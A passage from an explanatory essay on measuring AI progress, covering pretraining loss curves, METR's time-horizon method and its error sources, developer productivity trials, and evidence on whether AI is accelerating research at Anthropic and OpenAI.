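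gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's figures, published on December 4, are consistent with that. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Over the next seven months its released models improved at about the same rate, to 0.237, and its best internal model reached 0.225, which is about twice the earlier rate. The two companies use different test data, so only the relative changes are comparable, but nothing in Anthropic's series resembles a sevenfold acceleration.

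Both curves plot loss against dates, so neither tests a scaling law. Raschka says he would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute.

### Why a lower loss does not always mean a more capable model

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve partly to argue against using loss alone to limit AI development. His examples compare loss with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. That version includes many private benchmarks, so the last column of this table gives the public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* as a check:

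| | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 | 142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

The three Claude models have nearly equal losses, but the last scores about ten points above the first. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on both capability indices. That difference is unlikely to be noise, because GPT-4.5's range on the public index is 131 to 139 and o3's is 144 to 149. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

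The main reason is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. o3 learned through it to reason at length before answering, and pretraining loss doesn't measure this. In test theory's terms, loss is reliable but not fully valid, because it leaves out part of the attribute being measured. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's summary that a model's loss sets a lower bound on its capability but no upper bound.

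In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much improvement loss fails to capture. He measured the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models and found that loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in their ECI scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. His results were similar whether he measured loss on code or on web pages, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's choice of code. Ivanov doesn't know whether these results hold for the leading closed models.

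Loss is therefore a useful proxy for capability only when models have had similar later training. It can fail to reflect even basic ability. In Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could otherwise be arbitrarily capable.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, after seeing groundbreaking mathematics begin at about 0.76. OpenAI's best internal model has a loss of 0.732. OpenAI would enter the 0.68 to 0.70 range in about two and a half months at the recent rate, or about a year and a half at the earlier rate. These estimates don't specify what the new capabilities would be. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted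 which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates much further, from computing to technology as a whole. His law of accelerating returns holds that technological progress speeds up exponentially. In a 2006 essay introduced by Tucker, in *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, Kurzweil wrote that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives roughly that figure: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460.

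Nobody has defined a "year of progress" well enough for two people to count the same number of them, so the claim fails the first of the five tests. Without a definition, researchers can't estimate the error, repeat the measurement or check it against later events, and no result could count against the claim. Kurzweil supported the law with lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, that get closer together towards the present. But people remember recent events in finer detail, which would produce the same pattern even if progress were steady.

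Kurzweil's narrower claim about hardware was much more accurate, though slightly too optimistic. His essay predicts that technology's features will shrink more than fourfold in each dimension per decade. On a flat chip, fourfold shrinkage would fit 16 times as many features into the same area each decade, or about 84 times as many over 16 years. Nvidia's leading graphics chip of 2006 had 681 million transistors on 484 square millimetres, and its H100 of 2022 has about 70 times as many per square millimetre.

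He expects exponential growth to survive physical limits because a new technology has always replaced the old one, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. This has happened about four times since 1900, which is some evidence that it will happen again but not enough to establish a law. The pattern also concerns only the supply of computing power.

### Altman's logarithm

Sam Altman has said that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This fits the data better, because a power law with an exponent as small as 0.05 looks much like a logarithm over a moderate range. With that exponent, successive tenfold increases in compute cut the reducible loss by nearly equal amounts, from 100 to 89, 79 and 71. Microsoft AI (2026) similarly reports that during reinforcement learning, its model's scores on mathematics and coding tests rose in proportion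 to the logarithm of the number of training steps.

The statement only partly meets the five tests. Resources can be defined, although Altman doesn't say how to combine the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. The statement doesn't define intelligence, so the formula has no known error until someone substitutes a measure such as the ECI. Other researchers can then repeat the comparison, and new models can contradict the formula. Almost any steady rise would fit without such a measure, because the intelligence scale can be stretched, as the ECI's can.

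The formula also has no term for better methods, so at best it describes what happens when methods stay the same. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same resources produce a more capable model every year. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has recently contributed more than compute.

Taken alone, a logarithmic return on resources would predict slow progress, because each equal gain takes ten times the resources of the one before. Forecasts of a rapid rise to superintelligence therefore depend on spending that keeps multiplying or methods that keep improving, and the logarithmic relationship doesn't predict either.

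## Time horizons: measuring AI by the length of the tasks it completes

The AI evaluation organisation METR measures the work an AI system can do, which training compute and prediction error don't measure directly. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to the system, and works out the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the system fails half the time. METR calls this length the system's 50% time horizon.

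Many forecasters rely on the METR graph. The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario draws on the trend, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group called the graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

A time horizon of two hours means that an AI system succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread it as the time the system itself spends working. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

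### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Time people on the tasks. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. The people were professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
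2. Run the AI system about eight times on each task. A program scores each run, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail.
3. Fit a curve that relates the system's success rate to the logarithm of task length.
4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports the length at 80%.

The curve is

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

- p is the chance that the system completes the task.
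- t is the task's length in human working time.
- h is the system's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which is high if success falls off sharply as tasks get longer.
- σ is the same S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses.

When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%. The formula closely resembles the ECI's, but the ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from AI results, while METR measures each task's difficulty by testing people.

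Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6, roughly the average in the original data according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Its chance of success is σ(0.6), or 65%, on a 30-minute task and σ(−0.6), or 35%, on a two-hour task. An 80% chance requires σ(1.39), so the hour must be halved 1.39 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.3 times, which gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes.

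### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, the oldest, and 110 minutes for o3, the newest. Over the whole period the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

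In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, corrected or removed faulty ones, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the doubling times before and after the change:

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

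The long-run figure stayed the same, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. The recent doubling times shortened by about a fifth, although METR scored mostly the same models. On the revised tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

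Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that her own forecast for the year already looked much too low. She explains that the interval was so wide because the task suite was nearly saturated. By her count, Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

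METR needed longer tasks, and a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. This doubling time lies between the January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. The rapid recent growth has therefore continued on longer tasks, but this figure is no evidence that it has sped up again.

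### The judgement tasks

The November update also included tasks that call for judgement, because a program can't easily check much of the work in AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

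The models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. On test design, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, so the bar seems to have been low.

These ratings show improvement, but they are only ordinal, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. This is a serious gap for forecasts of self-improving AI, because choosing a research direction takes judgement, and it may take a long time to find out whether the choice was right.

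### How large the errors are

In March 2026, METR analysed the errors in its own estimates, mainly for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. The largest source of uncertainty was the choice of tasks. The suite has about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. A different selection could easily halve or double a model's estimated horizon.

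The task lengths are also rough. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and its researchers estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at 12 hours could therefore take 3 hours or 48.

These errors do not fully cancel out, because the tasks with the longest listed times probably include many whose times are too high, just as the top scorers in an exam include many who were lucky. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

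Failing very short tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon because of the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few failures make the whole curve shallower and move the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's score as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Using other reasonable curves instead of the logistic lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

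METR also checked whether models had an advantage on the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Without those tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine learning tasks on which the model did far better than the previous version. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably legitimate.

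The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon, because an error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

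ErnestScribbler also included failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages the times. In the original study, only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Including the failures makes those tasks count as harder and raises the AI horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, the doubling time could be wrong too, but the analysis could not test for this bias.

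### Extrapolating from 12 hours

If a horizon of h hours doubles every d months, it will be h × 2^(m ÷ d) hours after m months. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a year of growth gives

- 12 × 2^(12 ÷ 7) = 39 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months
- 12 × 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) = 121 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months.

The starting point is also uncertain, so the full range is much wider:

| Horizon at the start | After a year, doubling every 7 months | After a year, doubling every 3.6 months |
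|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 17 hours | 53 hours |
| 12 hours | 39 hours | 121 hours |
| 66 hours | 217 hours | 665 hours |

The lowest result is about two working days and the highest is about four working months. Over longer periods, the growth rate matters more than the starting point. Doubling the starting horizon means AI reaches any later horizon one doubling time sooner. But the forecasts from the two growth rates differ by a factor of 3 after one year and a factor of 9 after two.

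Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 was 3.8 doublings short of 167 hours. AI would reach that horizon in spring 2028 if the doubling time is seven months, or in spring 2027 if it is 3.6 months.

Later results have so far favoured the faster rate. Seven months after Opus 4.6, the horizon would be 24 hours at the slower rate and 46 hours at the faster one. GPT-6 Astra, in use by September, has a horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. This comparison is only a rough check, because METR used different tasks for the two models.

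METR defends the exponential curve because it fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve gives little information about where it will level off. These are good reasons to summarise past growth as exponential, but the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so the fit can't rule out a later slowdown.

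### What hours can and cannot measure

Working time is on a ratio scale, so a ten-hour task is twice as long as a five-hour one, and anyone who can hire programmers can check how long a task takes. The ECI has no comparable unit. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* praises METR's measure because it lets researchers compare very different tasks in a common unit.

But although task length is measured on a ratio scale, AI capability may not be, so a system whose horizon grows from five hours to ten is not necessarily twice as capable. As with the ECI, the trend looks different depending on the axis. The horizon curves steeply upwards on an ordinary axis and rises in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic one. Both plots show the task lengths correctly, but we can't use either to determine how fast capability is growing.

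METR also counts only work that people can't easily split up. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and searching ten million words for one fact doesn't count as a long task. Without this rule, a system could get a very long horizon from repetitive work that computers do easily.

The scale doesn't work for tasks that no human can do, because a task's length is the time that successful people took. Researchers can estimate how long an expert would need for a hard task, but only if an expert could complete it.

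A superintelligence would probably have no measurable time horizon. If a system succeeded at most tasks of every length that people can manage, its success curve would never fall to 50%. The measure couldn't distinguish that system from a far more capable one, just as an IQ test would give the same score to two machines that both outperform every living person. Time horizons also compare systems with skilled professionals, so even a very long horizon would not by itself show that a system exceeds the best people in each field.

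### Reliability and untidy work

A 50% success rate is too low for many practical uses, and horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. With a slope of 0.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a system with a one-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 18 seconds. This figure is extrapolated from a curve that fits very short tasks poorly. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

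A model that succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of a given length may still complete some of them every time and others never. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks it can do could rely on it more than a 50% success rate would justify.

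The most common criticism is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions and a program that can check the answer. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* points out that if vagueness makes a task harder for AI in ways its length doesn't capture, a suite of mostly clear tasks will overstate what AI can do.

Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is reassuring about the trend, though the test covered only tasks that a program could score. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

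Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also thinks the trend is misleading. He compares time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. At 80% success, the horizons he expected from the models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts.

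Naam's ratios depend on converting ECI scores into time horizons, so they don't directly compare with METR's measurements. Part of the gap may also come from whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Kwa and colleagues gave AI agents some of METR's own programming tasks, and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to do them as the people who maintained the code. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. If companies measure tasks by how long their experienced staff would take, their horizons should be several times shorter than METR's. That could explain much of the difference in horizon length, but not the slower growth.

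### Which tasks count, and whether longer means harder

When a test suite is small, a few tasks can strongly affect the result. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only six of the original tasks took between two and four hours, and that most of them were cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore raise its model's time horizon by training it on such contests, without making it better at other long tasks. METR has since added tasks and keeps most of them private, which makes such targeted training harder. It acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing the new tasks in its January revision.

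METR also replies that horizons have grown exponentially in other fields, though from very different levels. However, it left out benchmarks where the time humans took was only weakly related to AI success, because a time horizon would mean little there. The result therefore applies only to fields where longer tasks are clearly harder for AI.

Task length predicts difficulty fairly well in METR's own suite. In the original study, the logarithm of human completion time explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. But the relationship is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises steadily outside that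 range.

As a result, going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but doubt that equal multiples represent equal progress. The flat stretch could have made improvement look faster while the leading models were passing through it. The best models have since moved well beyond 30 minutes, so it can't explain their recent gains.

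No one knows whether length will keep tracking difficulty for tasks that take weeks or months. Finding out would be expensive, because METR would have to pay several experts to attempt each task. *BRIDGE (2026)* proposes predicting human times from AI results instead, so researchers wouldn't have to time people on every new benchmark. That would be much cheaper, but the predicted times would no longer be an independent check on the AI.

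## Evidence from inside AI companies that AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts of rapid superintelligence assume that AI speeds up AI research, so that each system helps people build a better one sooner. For a long time nobody could check this, because AI did too little of the work. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so researchers can measure whether it speeds up the research.

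### Two trials with software developers

The best way to find out whether AI saves time is a randomized trial. METR ran one from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%, although it had actually slowed them down. The slowdown result is out of date because it applies to the tools of early 2025, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to be careful with later claims that rest on what people report.

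In February 2026, METR published the results of a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the original trial took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.22 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.82). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time. The confidence intervals for both groups include AI making developers up to 9% slower.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer withholds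 the long task, the trial will measure no saving.

METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up and that the true gain was probably larger than the measured one, though how much larger is unknown.

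METR published its data, so outsiders can check the analysis. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. Developers withheld some tasks from the experiment, so no reanalysis can include them.

### How much faster people think they are

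Surveys give much higher figures. In a survey of AI use that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These answers can both be true, because people often use a faster tool for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved different people, so AI may have helped one group and slowed the other. But the trial's participants overestimated their own speed with AI, and the survey's respondents may have done the same.

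Anthropic's staff reported larger gains. The AI Futures Project cites an internal survey from April 2026 in which they said, on average, that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without them. The post calls this very unlikely. METR had already criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic used in a February risk report.

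### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

Both companies also publish records of what their AI systems do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
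|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI itself estimated how long the tasks would take people. Its researchers also decide which tasks to give agents, so a change in their choices could affect the figures. Even so, a doubling in seven months is a large improvement.

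Anthropic measures how much of its research Claude leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this measure as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successor. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026 and graded them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of it from a general instruction while a person supervised. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

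The weakness of this index is that Claude did the grading, with one copy studying how each task gets done and another assigning the level. The sharp rise may also be partly due to where the levels begin and end. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, so a modest improvement could have moved many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads".

Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. *When AI builds itself*, also from Anthropic, calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Tom's Hardware reports results from a recurring test in which models try to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.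 This doesn't mean that a company can train models 52 times as fast, because the test covers only one piece of code.

### From faster coding to better models

These figures lump together four quantities: how many tasks AI does, how much time that saves, how much research gets done, and how fast the models improve. A simple calculation shows that a gain can shrink at each step from the first to the last.

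1. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on coding, and AI does the coding eight times as fast. Those 20 hours become 2.5, but the 20 hours of reading, planning and discussion stay the same. The same work now takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher is 40 ÷ 22.5 = 1.78 times as fast.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard economic model in which labour and computing power matter equally, so research output is √(labour × computing power). If the computing power stays the same, output rises by a factor of √1.78 = 1.33.
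3. Models improve through better methods, which come from research, and through larger training runs, which come from spending. If each normally supplies half the progress, the new rate is 0.5 × 1.33 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.17 times the old one.

An eightfold gain in coding speed has become a 17% gain in the speed of progress.

The estimate of 1.78 is based on the assumption that every project needs the same mix of code and other work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this is too pessimistic, because researchers who can produce code more easily will choose projects that use more of it. Starting from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, Kwa (2026) finds that researchers must be more than twice as productive in every model he considers. For example, the square-root formula with equal weights for coding and other work gives a gain of √8 = 2.83. His result depends on new code being as good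 and as concise as the old, which Anthropic doubts, and Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

The last two steps of the calculation turn any estimate of researchers' speed into a rate of progress:

| Speed-up of researchers | Research output | Rate of model improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 (returning developers in the trial) | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 1.78 (coding eight times as fast, fixed mix) | 1.33 | 1.17 |
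| 2.83 (eight times as much code, flexible mix) | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| 4 (Anthropic's April staff survey) | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |

To double the rate of progress, AI would have to make researchers nine times as fast at everything they do. The exact number depends on the assumptions. If better methods supplied 80% of normal progress, a speed-up of about five times would be enough. OpenAI also expects a gap between these measures in its own data. In an earlier report with the same title, from September, it wrote that overall progress would probably not keep up with its counts of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

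### METR's assessment of Anthropic

It is therefore better to measure the rate of improvement directly, which METR tried to do at Anthropic in 2026, as Bot Mutiny describes in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

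METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. As with the ECI, the steps on Anthropic's index are equal only by convention, and its benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

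The result also depends on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. If the data for earlier years contain only released models, adding internal ones would exaggerate the acceleration somewhat, because a company has a model before the public does.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph and found another pattern that fits it well. The scores jump once when the larger Mythos models arrive, then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's analysis rules out a jump with no change in slope, but not a jump followed by a faster rise. The difference between a jump and a faster rise matters for forecasts because a company can't repeat a one-off jump every year just by using AI more.

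METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8, and if it rose only to 1.3, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

It is harder to show that AI is speeding up progress than to show that progress is speeding up, because progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and traced it to reasoning models, which came from a new training method rather than from AI doing research. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers see "signs of life".

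### Who can check METR's estimate

Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check how METR reached its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since rivals could use a good explanation of why research is going faster to speed up their own. But without the evidence, readers have to rely on METR's judgement in attributing the speedup to AI in particular.

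METR has some conflicts of interest, most of which it discloses. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

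In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to METR's close ties to the industry and notes that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He says Anthropic commissioned it. Anthropic did invite METR, but Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

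In August, Anthropic's public statements about how much AI was speeding up research were more cautious than its private ones, even though the company was about to sell shares and might have wanted to look fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of its risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might well be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning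 threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

There is some support from outside METR's report. Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks before it, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks. The public ECI has also been above its trend recently, though this doesn't show why. No one has yet made a comparable outside assessment of another company.

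### Naam's doubts and the case for earlier dates

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) is the most detailed sceptical reading of the evidence. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, published it on the blog Noahpinion in September, six weeks before METR's report. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he denies that this will turn into a runaway process. By his calculation, the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to keep itself going. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that large gains in AI activity produce sharply diminishing returns, and that each further improvement takes more resources than the last. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data. He admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated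 AI, and calls for better data.

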